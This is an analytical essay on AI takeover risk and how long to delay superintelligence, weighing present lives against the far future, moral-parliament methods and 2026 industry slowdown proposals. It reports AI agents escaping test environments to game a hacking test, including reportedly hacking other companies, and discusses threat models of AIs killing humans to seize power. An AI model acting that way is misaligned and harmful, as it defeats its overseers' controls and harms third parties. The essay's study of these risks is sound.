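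Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50 per cent. He thinks people would most likely die because AIs were fighting each other. Moving a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole, but it could decide which of them wins. Weak AIs might also kill many people in order to take over, or make threats and carry them out. Other AIs might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning Earth into a data centre. He considers all of these more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it does not care about them at all.

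Christiano also gave a broader estimate, a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete, quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He put the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent, and half of that is 11 per cent, so he presumably expected many of the deaths to come from something other than a takeover.

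### The case that nobody would be spared

Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them for several independent reasons. It could get useful energy from burning the biosphere. If it enclosed the sun to collect its power, the Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter disputes the last reason, arguing that several superintelligent guards for every human would use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

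An easygoing AI might take what it needed and stop. Yudkowsky expects companies to replace such AIs with more tenacious ones, because solving difficult and profitable problems takes tenacity. His example is an OpenAI model from 2024 that was taking a hacking test when the target computer failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the target and read the answer from its records. This is good evidence that training for results can produce persistence, but weaker evidence that a persistent AI would place no value at all on human life.

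Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that a powerful and wholly indifferent AI would kill people, but they disagree about how likely total indifference is. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. Christiano replies that humans, the only intelligent species we have observed, care a little about the wishes of weaker creatures even though nobody designed them to. He thinks the chance that AIs would care a little could be as low as about half, but not close to zero.

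Critics answer that this sort of kindness may not survive careful thought. In the discussion of Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one reader who loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well admits he would not miss them if there were none in the future. An AI that was fond of humans might likewise prefer to create its own improved version. Christiano thinks most people would ask the creatures they were helping what they wanted, find that the creatures did not want to be killed, and leave them alive.

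That seems right about most people, but it is weak evidence about AIs that arise in a completely different way. Another participant notes that an AI that devotes a trillionth of its concern to kindness could devote another trillionth to cruelty or domination. Survivors might then face something worse than death, which would take the AI no more resources than kindness. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a later attempt to restart the debate, describes the question as unresolved. Greenblatt's 50 per cent and Yudkowsky's near-certainty are both judgements about AIs that nobody has built.

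### What the survivors would have lost

Suppose the AIs leave humanity a trillionth of 10²⁰ stars. That is 100 million stars, enough to support about 120 million people for each person now alive. Someone who wants comfort and security for herself and her family has lost almost nothing. Someone whose preferences are linear in the share of the universe that human values shape has lost all but a trillionth. (With logarithmic preferences, and death as bad as bare subsistence, about 40 per cent of the value remains.)

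On the person-affecting view, how many people survive matters far more than how much of space humanity controls. Suppose half of the people now alive die in the takeover and the others live another 1,400 years. Average remaining life is then 700 years, compared with 40 if nobody ever builds superintelligence. By Bostrom's simplest measure, people should therefore prefer building superintelligence to never building it, even if a takeover were certain. This result depends on how well the AIs treat the survivors. If survivors only live out ordinary lives, the average is 20 years, half of what people have now. With half of people dead, the takeover is better on this measure only if survivors can expect more than 80 years.

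The same assumption weakens the case for waiting. The government in the earlier example faces a 10 per cent risk that it can halve in ten years. If the risk is of a takeover that kills half of the people and leaves the rest with long lives, the average life is 1,330 years if the government launches now and about 1,276 if it waits, at the present death rate. Waiting therefore shortens the average life by 54 years, compared with 16 when the risk was that everyone would die.

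Life expectancy doesn't measure people's control over their own affairs, and even those with very modest wants may object strongly to losing it. Nesov supposes that the AIs would make humanity harmless, perhaps by denying it direct access to the physical world. People could then govern themselves only within limits the AIs set, and they could neither enforce the arrangement nor leave it. Having only a small share of matter would also eventually limit how long their civilisation could last, because stars burn out and black holes evaporate.

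The next table compares three outcomes for people with different values. It assumes that survivors live well and that the AIs take nearly everything.

| What someone values | Everyone survives | Half survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, comfortable lives for people now alive | nearly full value | about half | none |
| A universe shaped by human values (linear) | about a trillionth | about a trillionth | none |
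| Total welfare, if AIs' lives are as good as humans' | nearly full value | nearly full value | nearly full value |

For someone in the middle row, it hardly matters whether Greenblatt or Yudkowsky is right about deaths. Soares writes that he has not thought much about the exact fate of the survivors, because it matters little compared with the loss of the universe. A commenter replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. If the chance of death is closer to even, telling these people that it is almost certain would frighten them into supporting a policy whose main benefit is something they value much less. The commenter is right that the difference between the two risks matters to them, although a 50 per cent chance of death given a takeover is still high.

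Nesov concludes from the middle row that if humanity waited 1,000 years for superintelligence, it would lose about one part in 5 million of the endowment to receding galaxies and might keep most of the rest. He dismisses the worry that something else would destroy civilisation first, arguing that nearly all such dangers are man-made and that a world able to enforce so long a pause could probably control them too.

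This argument overlooks the possibility that governments might agree on AI and still fight a nuclear war, but his conclusion does not depend on it. At a background risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity has about an 11 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If it then had a 50 per cent chance of keeping most of the endowment, the overall chance would be about 5 per cent, more than double Nesov's estimate of 2 per cent for the present course. Everyone now alive would die long before the 1,000 years were up, unless medicine or cryonics saved them, so someone in the top row has no reason to agree.

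### Could AIs supply the value themselves?

The bottom row of the table depends on a claim about AIs' own lives. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett argues that AIs whose goals differ from ours would probably still be conscious and share many human moral concepts. He would give them legal rights and some control of the future, as people do for children who do not share all of their parents' values. He considers it largely arbitrary, from an impartial point of view, to favour human values over those of AIs.

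If Barnett is right, Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste does not straightforwardly apply to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the reachable universe empty, but AIs that killed everyone could go on to settle it, and on the total view their welfare would count as much as anyone's. Barnett accepts that the deaths of people now alive would be terrible, but he thinks the usual case for delay depends on an unstated premise that the human species should be the one to carry on. He allows that a utilitarian case for delay is possible, but objects that its supporters rarely argue for the claims about AI that it would need.

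If the distant future doesn't decide the matter, the choice depends largely on what happens to people now alive. In Barnett's calculation, a ten-year pause that halves a 2 per cent risk prevents about 80 million expected deaths, while some 680 million people die of causes that advanced medicine might have prevented. If a takeover would kill only half of humanity, the pause prevents about 40 million expected deaths.

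On the total view, this argument succeeds only if the two futures are close enough in value. Let a be the value of a future under AI control, as a share of the value of one under human control. If the government's ten-year wait cuts the risk of takeover from 10 to 5 per cent, the expected gain is 0.05 × (1 − a) of the value of a future under human control. The table shows when this gain is larger than the loss from waiting.

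| What the ten years cost | Waiting is better if an AI future is worth |
|---|---|
| Receding galaxies only | at least one part in 25 million less than a human one |
| Also a 1 per cent background risk per century | less than about 98 per cent of a human one |
| Also a 20 per cent background risk per century | less than about 57 per cent of a human one |

If background risk is low, even a modest expectation that AIs would do worse than us justifies waiting, but if it is high, Barnett only needs to show that they would do somewhat more than half as well. He thinks the uncertainty is symmetrical, since AI civilisation might be better or worse than ours, and recommends suspending judgement. But the government still has to choose, and if its best guess is that the two futures are equally good, it should launch now. A small change in that guess, in either direction, could change the answer.

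One reason to lean towards the human future is that AIs may have no welfare at all. Barnett replies that many effective altruists, whose case for delay he is criticising, think consciousness depends on what a system computes, not what it is made of. He also expects commercial pressure to produce AIs that plan and pursue goals. But a system could pursue goals without anything feeling good or bad to it. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AIs lack welfare, and their future is otherwise as good as ours, then a is 0.5 and waiting wins in every row. Digital minds might hold more happiness than biological ones, but this doesn't favour AI control, because a civilisation under human control could create happy digital minds too.

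AIs with rich inner lives might also fill the universe with things of no value to anyone, as in the standard example of an AI that turns all matter into paperclips. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano describes how defenders of AI successors respond. They think real AIs would have goals at least as intricate as ours, and that it is unrealistic to imagine them repeating a single pattern for ever. They add that humans should not make enormous sacrifices, or keep AIs as permanent slaves, merely to make sure that human values prevail. But intricate goals need not be good. Forethought's arguments that most futures fall far short of the best apply to AIs as well, and if an AI had just killed billions of people to gain power, that would be some evidence that it treats other minds badly.

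Other critics reject the charge of arbitrariness. They argue that every judgement about which future is better has to start from someone's values, and that a utilitarian who counts sentient beings but not rocks has also drawn a line between what matters and what doesn't. They add that people share far more with their children than with a machine, and that people inherit obligations from earlier generations and owe some to later ones, so they may have no right to hand the world to someone else. Barnett asks whose values "human values" are, given how deeply people disagree, and suggests replacing the phrase with "North American values" to see how it sounds.

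The critics have a reasonable defence of caring about humanity in particular, but by using it they concede much of what Barnett set out to show. A person who wants delay because she wants human values to last may be right to want it, but she is not relying on impartial concern for welfare alone.

Barnett doubts that many people feel this way. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys a century of utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens inherit the world. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and a new population of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the first future is also much better for the people choosing, so their choice would show only that they do not put the survival of the species above everything else. To find out how much they care about it, one would have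 to ask what they would give up for human successors if their own lives otherwise went equally well in both futures.

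## How should someone decide who gives weight to both present lives and the far future?

Many people hold a mixture of the person-affecting view and the total view. Someone may care a great deal about their family and friends, who would need only a modest share of the world's resources to live well, and also care somewhat about the long-run future, with no limit beyond which more good lives stop mattering to them. Or they may be unsure which view is right and assign each a probability of being true, called a credence. The arithmetic is much the same in both cases, except that the first uses weights and the second uses credences.

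### Sharing the stars is easy

Suppose this person has to divide 10²⁰ stars between people now alive and the long-run future. Giving R stars to people now alive has a value of R/(R + 1), which reaches half its upper limit at a single star. Giving the rest to the long-run future has a value of 1 − R/10²⁰. If both values have equal weight, the best division gives people now alive about ten billion stars, or slightly more than one each. Each value is then only about one part in ten billion below its maximum.

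She can divide the universe without deciding how much each concern matters, because the weights hardly change the best division. If she cares 99 times as much about people now alive, the best number of stars to give them rises to 100 billion, which is still only a billionth of the total. Two linear concerns that need different uses of the galaxies cannot both do so well, because a star used for one is unavailable to the other.

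### There is only one launch date

Someone who gives weight to both present lives and the far future has to choose a single launch date, because superintelligence can't be launched both early and late. The table shows the best wait for each concern on its own, assuming that the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls at a steady rate. In this calculation, people now alive die at the present rate of 0.75 per cent a year until the launch and have 1,400 years of life if it goes well.

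| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait for people now alive (risk at launch) | Best wait for the far future, if only galaxies are lost | The same, with a 1 per cent background risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 8.6 years (3 per cent) | 86 years | 27 years |
| A twentieth | 10.7 years (12 per cent) | about 350 years | 90 years |

In the first row, a compromise requires a fairly small sacrifice. Launching after 20 years would reduce the risk to about 0.2 per cent, and people now alive would lose about 5 per cent of their expected remaining life. In the second row, the launch date that suits people now alive leaves a 12 per cent risk to the whole future. But at the assumed death rate, about half of those people would be dead after 90 years, and more than nine in ten after 350.

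The conflict can disappear if each extra year of life is worth much less than the one before. In the government's choice, where waiting ten years halves a 10 per cent risk, people now alive gain from waiting once γ is above about 0.57. But if every extra year counts equally, waiting shortens the expected life of each person now alive by about 16 years, or 131 billion years in total, while making a long future five percentage points more likely.

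### When the larger number wins

She could act on the view she finds most likely. With 60 per cent credence in the person-affecting view and 40 per cent in the total view, she would launch now. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) shows that this rule can make someone act on a view she thinks is probably false. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism but divides that credence equally among ten versions of it, so that each has only 9 per cent. If she gives egoism the other 10 per cent, she has to act as an egoist. The rule also does not account for how much is at stake according to each view.

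Someone could instead treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, and multiply an option's value on each view by her credence in that view. *Moral Uncertainty*, a 2020 book by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, defends this approach. If a year of life counts equally on both views and each future life lasts a century, waiting ten years is better whenever her credence in the total view exceeds the following level.

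| Future lives if civilisation survives | Credence in the total view needed to favour waiting |
|---|---|
| 10³⁵ | 1 in 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 380,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 72 per cent |

With either of the larger futures, the total view determines the choice even for someone who is almost certain that it is false. The same problem arises if she is instead sure of a view that gives some weight to both present and future lives. If she cares a millionth as much about each future life as about a present one, 10³⁵ future lives still count as much as 10²⁹ present ones.

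Greaves and Ord (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*. As the possible future population grows, the stakes on the total view grow without limit. On the rival views they examine, including the person-affecting view and the view that only average welfare matters, the strength of the case for the risky option stays below a fixed limit. In one of their examples, the present generation gives up 0.1 per cent of its welfare to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, the stakes are 99 times as large on the total view as on the person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1 per cent in the total view is enough to favour the sacrifice.

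The result has an exception in critical-level views, which hold that an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. Giving some credence to these views has the same effect as raising the total view's threshold, so if future lives would be mediocre, their huge number could count against survival.

Many people take this result as a reason to doubt the method. Newberry and Ord call the problem fanaticism, and give the example of a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a person. Someone who thought this theory almost certainly false might still have to organise her life around it. The total view is far more plausible than that theory, but under this method it would determine the choice even if it were no more plausible.

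### The choice of scale

The calculation assumed that a year of life is worth the same on both views. Neither view requires this, though it is a natural assumption because the two seem to agree about what is good for a person and disagree only about which people count.

Greaves and Ord compare a population of 4 people with an average welfare of 50 and a population of 16 with an average of 25. The smaller population is better by 25 on average welfare, and the larger is better by 200 on total welfare. Weighting these differences by equal credence in the two standards favors the larger population. But the average standard could equally well use units a million times smaller, making the averages 50 million and 25 million, and the same method would then favor the smaller population. The method gives no answer unless something fixes how the two standards' units compare.

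One proposal is to give every view equal influence by rescaling them so that the gap between the best and worst cases is the same size on each. This leaves open whether the cases are just the two options or all possible outcomes, from immediate extinction to 1,400 years of life for everyone and a full future for civilisation. If the range covers all possible outcomes, waiting loses 16 years out of 1,400 on the person-affecting view, or 1.1 per cent of the range, and gains 5 per cent of the range on the total view.

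| What is equal on both views | Credence needed to favour waiting | Choice at 40 per cent credence in the total view | Choice at 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of life, with 10¹⁶ future lives | 1 in 380,000 | Wait | Wait |
| The range of all possible outcomes | 19 per cent | Wait | Launch |
| The gap between the two options | 50 per cent | Launch | Launch |

Whether the woman should wait or launch therefore depends on the scale, even if her credences and the facts stay the same. Greaves and Ord also conclude that "all bets are off" if the scale depends on the structure of the views instead of on what they value.

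An awkward feature of the equal-say scales is that options nobody intends to choose can change the decision. If the government added "never launch" to its list, the worst option for people now alive would leave them only 40 years. The 16 years lost by waiting would then be a small part of the range between their best and worst options, which would weaken the case for launching now even if everyone rejected the new option.

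Someone who has settled how much weight to give present lives and the far future can avoid the problem by asking what she would give up. The online post *Guys I might be an e/acc* tries this for a ten-year pause in AI development that halves a 10 per cent risk of AI killing everyone. (An "e/acc", or effective accelerationist, wants technology to advance faster.) The post assumes that without the pause, AI that cures mortality arrives in 40 years. The pause then leads to 600 million more ordinary deaths and prevents 400 million expected deaths from AI, a net increase of 200 million.

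The author would put 100 times as much effort into preventing those 200 million deaths as into preventing humanity from dying out painlessly in two centuries. By that standard, humanity's continuation is worth about 2 million lives. Humanity's continuation would have to be worth 4 billion lives to justify the pause, because a 5 per cent chance of saving humanity has to outweigh 200 million deaths.

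A commenter objected to counting deaths instead of years. If everyone were certain to die from AI, a ten-year pause would give 8 billion people ten more years each, yet counting deaths would make the pause look like pure loss. Another commenter noted that the 200 million is only about 6 per cent of the total deaths, so small errors could reverse the result. The author agreed that the numbers were very rough and ended up only "extremely weakly" opposed to a pause.

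In the government's case, the corresponding question is whether humanity's continuation is worth more than 320 extra years of life for everyone now alive (16 years divided by 5 per cent). Few people could answer that confidently, but they can at least see what they are comparing.

### A parliament of views

Bostrom and Ord proposed another method, the moral parliament. Each moral view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the person's credence in that view. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions. No lottery is actually held, and the option with the most votes wins.

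Suppose that 60 delegates hold the person-affecting view and 40 the total view, and that they are deciding whether to launch now or in ten years. If they fail to agree, they expect a 40 per cent chance of the ten-year wait. The wait would reduce the life expectancy of people now alive by an average of between six and seven years, and raise the chance of a long future by two percentage points.

But if the risk falls steadily over the decade, people now alive lose only about two years from a five-year wait, and the chance of a long future rises by 2.9 points. Both groups prefer this wait, or any wait between about three and seven years, to the lottery. The parliament reaches this result without comparing a year of present life with a year of future life, and a view cannot gain seats merely because more is at stake under it.

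The outcome depends on the agenda. If it includes everyday decisions, the total-view delegates would give up their votes on nearly all of them in exchange for a longer wait. If it includes who will control the galaxies, the person-affecting delegates could demand an early launch in exchange for their votes on that question, even though they have little use for galaxies. The total-view delegates would agree, giving up the five percentage points they gain from waiting ten years to avoid a 60 per cent chance of losing the galaxies. A trade over something one side never wanted seems a poor reason for a person to change her mind about the launch date.

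Separate votes can also produce a circle, in which a majority prefers launching now to waiting five years, waiting five years to waiting ten, and waiting ten years to launching now. Newberry and Ord note that separate votes can even lead to a series of decisions that every view considers worse than another available series. Putting every decision of a lifetime into a single vote would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. They recommend using common sense to choose which decisions to bring to the parliament.

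### Wei Dai's bargain

In October 2014, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory on the forum LessWrong, asked what would happen if the delegates could also trade votes between possible universes. The best current estimate is that our universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ operations before it can no longer sustain life, though people once thought it might support unlimited computation.

Dai imagines two people at a time when the universe seemed equally likely to be small or large. In this version the large universe is finite too, but its size is too great to express with ordinary exponents. Tom is a total utilitarian who hardly discounts the future, and Eve cares about herself and mostly about the near term. They agree that Tom will give Eve his entire million dollars if the universe turns out to be small, and that Eve will give Tom 100,000 dollars if it turns out to be large.

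Eve's expected gain is 450,000 dollars. Tom expects to lose money, but the deal is good for him as long as a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe as in the small one. He has no doubt that it does, because so many more possible lives are at stake there.

For the same reason, delegates in a moral parliament who care about astronomical waste would have traded their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Since we seem to live in a small universe, Dai's parliament should now consist almost entirely of delegates who care little about astronomical waste. The cosmic endowment would then carry little weight in his decisions, even though it is enormous by ordinary standards.

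Dai noticed that he still cared about it, and no such trade had ever taken place. He asked whether he should act as if it had. Updateless decision theory, which he helped develop and which remains unproven, recommends following the policy that would have looked best before one learned one's situation. He also asked whether the delegates should make such deals from now on, since cosmology remains uncertain.

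The effect on the launch date may be smaller than it sounds. If the 40 total-view delegates had sold 36 of their seats, the longest wait that the other side would accept would fall from about seven years to about four. Some wait would still be acceptable because people now alive also benefit from some delay, and would do best with a wait of about 1.8 years.

One commenter on Dai's post objected that a parliament should not redistribute power unconditionally, but should agree on where resources go depending on what it learns. Another answered that both sides would support the deal even though it makes the parliament less responsive to later discoveries if the future turns out to be short. Eve's side wants Tom's to have less power in any case, and Tom's side will give up power in the near term to have more if the future is open-ended. So the objection doesn't show that the delegates would refuse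 the deal.

A stronger objection is that people may be unable to keep their side of the deal. If the universe had turned out to be large, the self-interested part of a person would have owed the altruistic part a great sacrifice. But people who give up too much comfort often work less well, so that sacrifice might never have been possible. In that case, the altruistic part would owe nothing in a small universe.

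The same commenter argued that ordinary learning explains any reasonable change. A philanthropist who discovers that the future could be larger or smaller than she thought has a reason to spend more or less on it. But this explanation supports a much weaker conclusion than Dai's. A universe with 10¹²⁰ operations still has room for an astronomical number of lives, so on the total view its future remains far more important than anything in the present.

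Someone else suggested that the puzzle shows a fault in the parliament itself. Dai said it had made him more sceptical of the model, but he thought the fault would be hard to avoid in other models. If views cannot trade, a person may choose an option that is worse than another according to all her views, but if they can, his conclusion seems to follow. In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, a 2019 thread that richard_ngo started on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai called this a central open problem for moral uncertainty in general and said that philosophers had done very little work on it. A commenter there proposed separating impatience from selfishness, with delegates for each combination of the two, but suspected that similar problems would return in another form.

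Other commenters questioned the physics. If the universe might be infinite, the expected amount of computation is infinite too, and comparing expected values no longer works. The expansion of space limits how much of an infinite universe anyone can reach, but it does not make the probability of unlimited computation exactly zero.

Dai was more cautious in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), where he allowed that a total utilitarian might reject the argument. He then considered whether we could create value outside this universe, for example by influencing a larger world that runs ours as a simulation. A commenter replied that even someone who cared mostly about larger universes should probably prevent waste in this one, so that a future civilisation would have the resources to explore such possibilities. If that is right, the total-view delegates had a reason to keep their influence over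 decisions about this universe.

Dai's argument shows that a person's credence in a view need not determine how much influence the view should have in every situation. It is a much weaker reason to ignore the cosmic endowment, because it relies on a hypothetical deal, a disputed decision theory and the assumption that the other side could have kept its part of the deal.

### One voice or a verdict?

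On LessWrong, Bostrom described the person-affecting stance of his 2026 paper as a possible "caucus in a 'moral parliament'". He had likewise studied the impersonal view on its own in his earlier papers on astronomical waste and existential risk.

Jan Kulveit expected people to quote the results as if they supported a policy, despite the paper's disclaimers. Bostrom found this plausible and said it was also true of much of his other work. The user habryka put more of the blame on the paper, saying it often drops the "if" and states conclusions as though they followed from all relevant considerations. His example was its claim that surgery is the appropriate comparison for developing superintelligence. Bostrom pointed out that the title restricts the paper to considerations for existing people. Habryka answered that readers could not tell from the title that the analysis leaves out existing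 people's concern for humanity's future.

Another commenter argued that the project is worthwhile because people do use this sort of view to justify building advanced AI. That is a good reason to study it, but habryka's complaint about the wording still stands. A parliament also needs to know how strongly each caucus prefers its chosen date. In the government's case, people now alive would do best with a wait of 1.8 years, but waiting five years would shorten their expected life by only about three years out of more than 1,200. Someone who hears only the first figure could easily mistake a mild preference for a strong objection to waiting longer.

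## What would a slowdown of a year or two have to achieve?

The ten-year halt in the running example is imaginary, but in 2026 the people who build AI began to propose much shorter delays. The arithmetic in the earlier sections shows how far the risk would have to fall to justify a delay of even one year.

### What the AI companies proposed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of faster progress, later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society could prepare.

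A week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

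Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, though not stop training them. If this brought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers spent the time on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), he believed it could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He proposed three steps:

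- outside evaluators who work inside each company with the access of an employee;
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries;
- an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments, with checks on whether they comply.

Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

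OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests.

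On the same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, although thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they lack the full access Anthropic promised. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A few weeks earlier, the research organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

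### What one year has to buy

Each year 0.75% of people die. If superintelligence would have saved them all, then on a simple count of deaths, a year's delay has to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone by 0.75 percentage points. On the total view, if the only loss is from galaxies receding out of reach, a reduction of one part in 10 billion is enough at Christiano's rate of loss, or one in 5 billion at Ord's.

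Counting the deaths during a one-year delay slightly overstates how much the delay must reduce the risk from AI to benefit people now alive. If the risk today is 10 per cent, a tenth of those who die during the year would have died in an immediate launch anyway. Everyone else gets an extra year of ordinary life, even if the later launch kills them. Assuming 1,400 years of life after a successful launch, and the present death rate until then, the risk must fall by 0.61 percentage points.

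| What counts, if the risk today is 10 per cent | Fall in risk that one year has to bring |
|---|---|
| Total view, only galaxies lost | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 5 billion |
| Total view, with a 1 per cent background risk per century | 0.009 points |
| Total view, with a 20 per cent background risk per century | 0.2 points |
| Deaths, if AI would have prevented all of them | 0.75 points |
| Deaths, if AI would have prevented half | 0.38 points |
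| Deaths, if AI would have prevented a tenth | 0.08 points |
| Years of life, each worth the same | 0.61 points |
| Years of life, γ = 0.26 | 0.56 points |
| Years of life, γ = 0.5 | 0.31 points |

The two moral views differ by a factor of tens of millions if delay loses us only galaxies, but by a factor of only about three if there is a background risk of 20 per cent a century. For a delay this short, someone unsure which view is right may therefore learn more from studying pandemics and nuclear war than from settling the moral question.

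Bostrom also notes that new medicines have to pass long clinical trials and then reach the whole world, so AI short of superintelligence would be unlikely to reduce death rates quickly. A delay would still lead to more deaths, even though hardly anyone who dies this year could have been saved. If treatments always arrive ten years after the launch, launching a year later means they arrive a year later, and the people who die as a result are those who, without them, die in the eleventh year. Measured in years of life, the required fall is still 0.60 points with a lag of 20 years. It might be higher, because people now alive will be older by then. If 1 per cent of them were dying each year, it would be about 0.8 points.

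Slow medical progress makes a slowdown less harmful only if something other than the lack of superintelligence limits that progress. Suppose the treatments are ten years away mainly because hospitals, factories and trials need that long, and much of this work can continue during the slowdown. If a year without superintelligence then delays the treatments by only three months, the required reduction in risk drops to about 0.14 points.

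The rows with diminishing returns apply the curve to each person's remaining years. Above a γ of about 0.59, waiting a year comes out ahead even if the risk does not fall at all, but only because the formula counts life from today. If it counts life from birth, the risk must still fall by about 0.53 points to justify the wait for a 30-year-old at γ = 0.9. So diminishing returns support a one-year delay less than the table suggests, unless people really value the next year far more than the years after it.

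### How large is the danger to begin with?

Recent estimates of AI risk are few and informal. The Indian Express reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 because he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The survey Jones cited in 2025 gave a median of 5 or 10 per cent among AI researchers. Anthropic's August 2026 report raised its rating of the risk of its models behaving in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", but these ratings are not numbers that can be used in a formula.

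The calculation requires the risk of a launch today, which none of these figures measures exactly. A forecast for the next decade also takes into account the chance that superintelligence does not arrive and any safety work the forecaster expects. The next table shows how much of the risk a one-year delay would have to remove to be worthwhile for people now alive, counting each year of life equally.

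| Risk if launched now | Fall needed from one year | As a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.67 points | two-thirds |
| 5 per cent | 0.64 points | 13 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.61 points | 6 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 0.49 points | 2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.30 points | 0.6 per cent |

If the risk from AI is above about 90 per cent, a one-year delay is worthwhile even if it achieves nothing, because another year of ordinary life is worth more than a small chance of a long life. For people who put the risk at 1 per cent, a year's delay is worthwhile on selfish grounds only if safety research removes most of that risk within the year. They have little selfish reason to wait, but on the total view they still have reason to wait if the background risk is low.

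Amodei did not say how large a reduction in risk he meant by "greatly". If two years of work halved a 10 per cent risk, the gain would be 5 percentage points, about four times the 1.2 points needed to make a two-year slowdown worthwhile for people now alive. If the work removed only a tenth of the risk, the gain would be 1 point, just short of that threshold.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks a year or two is far too short. He expects that it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and doubts that anyone is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He may be right even if a single year is worthwhile. A year that reduces the risk from 10 per cent to 9 passes the test in the table but leaves a risk that few people would call small. The same test applies to each further year, until safety work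 slows down too much.

### How much time the measures buy

The 2026 measures would delay dangerous AI by much less than a year. Amodei's proposed law would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how long such measures would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. For the training delay, the estimate is for the arrival of dangerous capabilities instead. The last two columns of the table show the number of ordinary deaths during each delay and how far the risk would have to fall from 10 per cent to offset them, measured in years of life.

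| Measure | Median delay | Deaths in that time | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | 2 to 3 days | 340,000 to 510,000 | at most 0.005 points |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | about 4 weeks | 4.8 million | 0.05 points |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 18 to 26 million | 0.18 to 0.25 points |
| One year | 1 year | 62 million | 0.61 points |

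The six-week pause causes so little overall delay because research continues during it, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. This also keeps the downside small, since Anthropic's safety staff get six more weeks before training starts while everyone else waits two or three days longer for any benefits. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to making them safe, which could well matter more than the pause.

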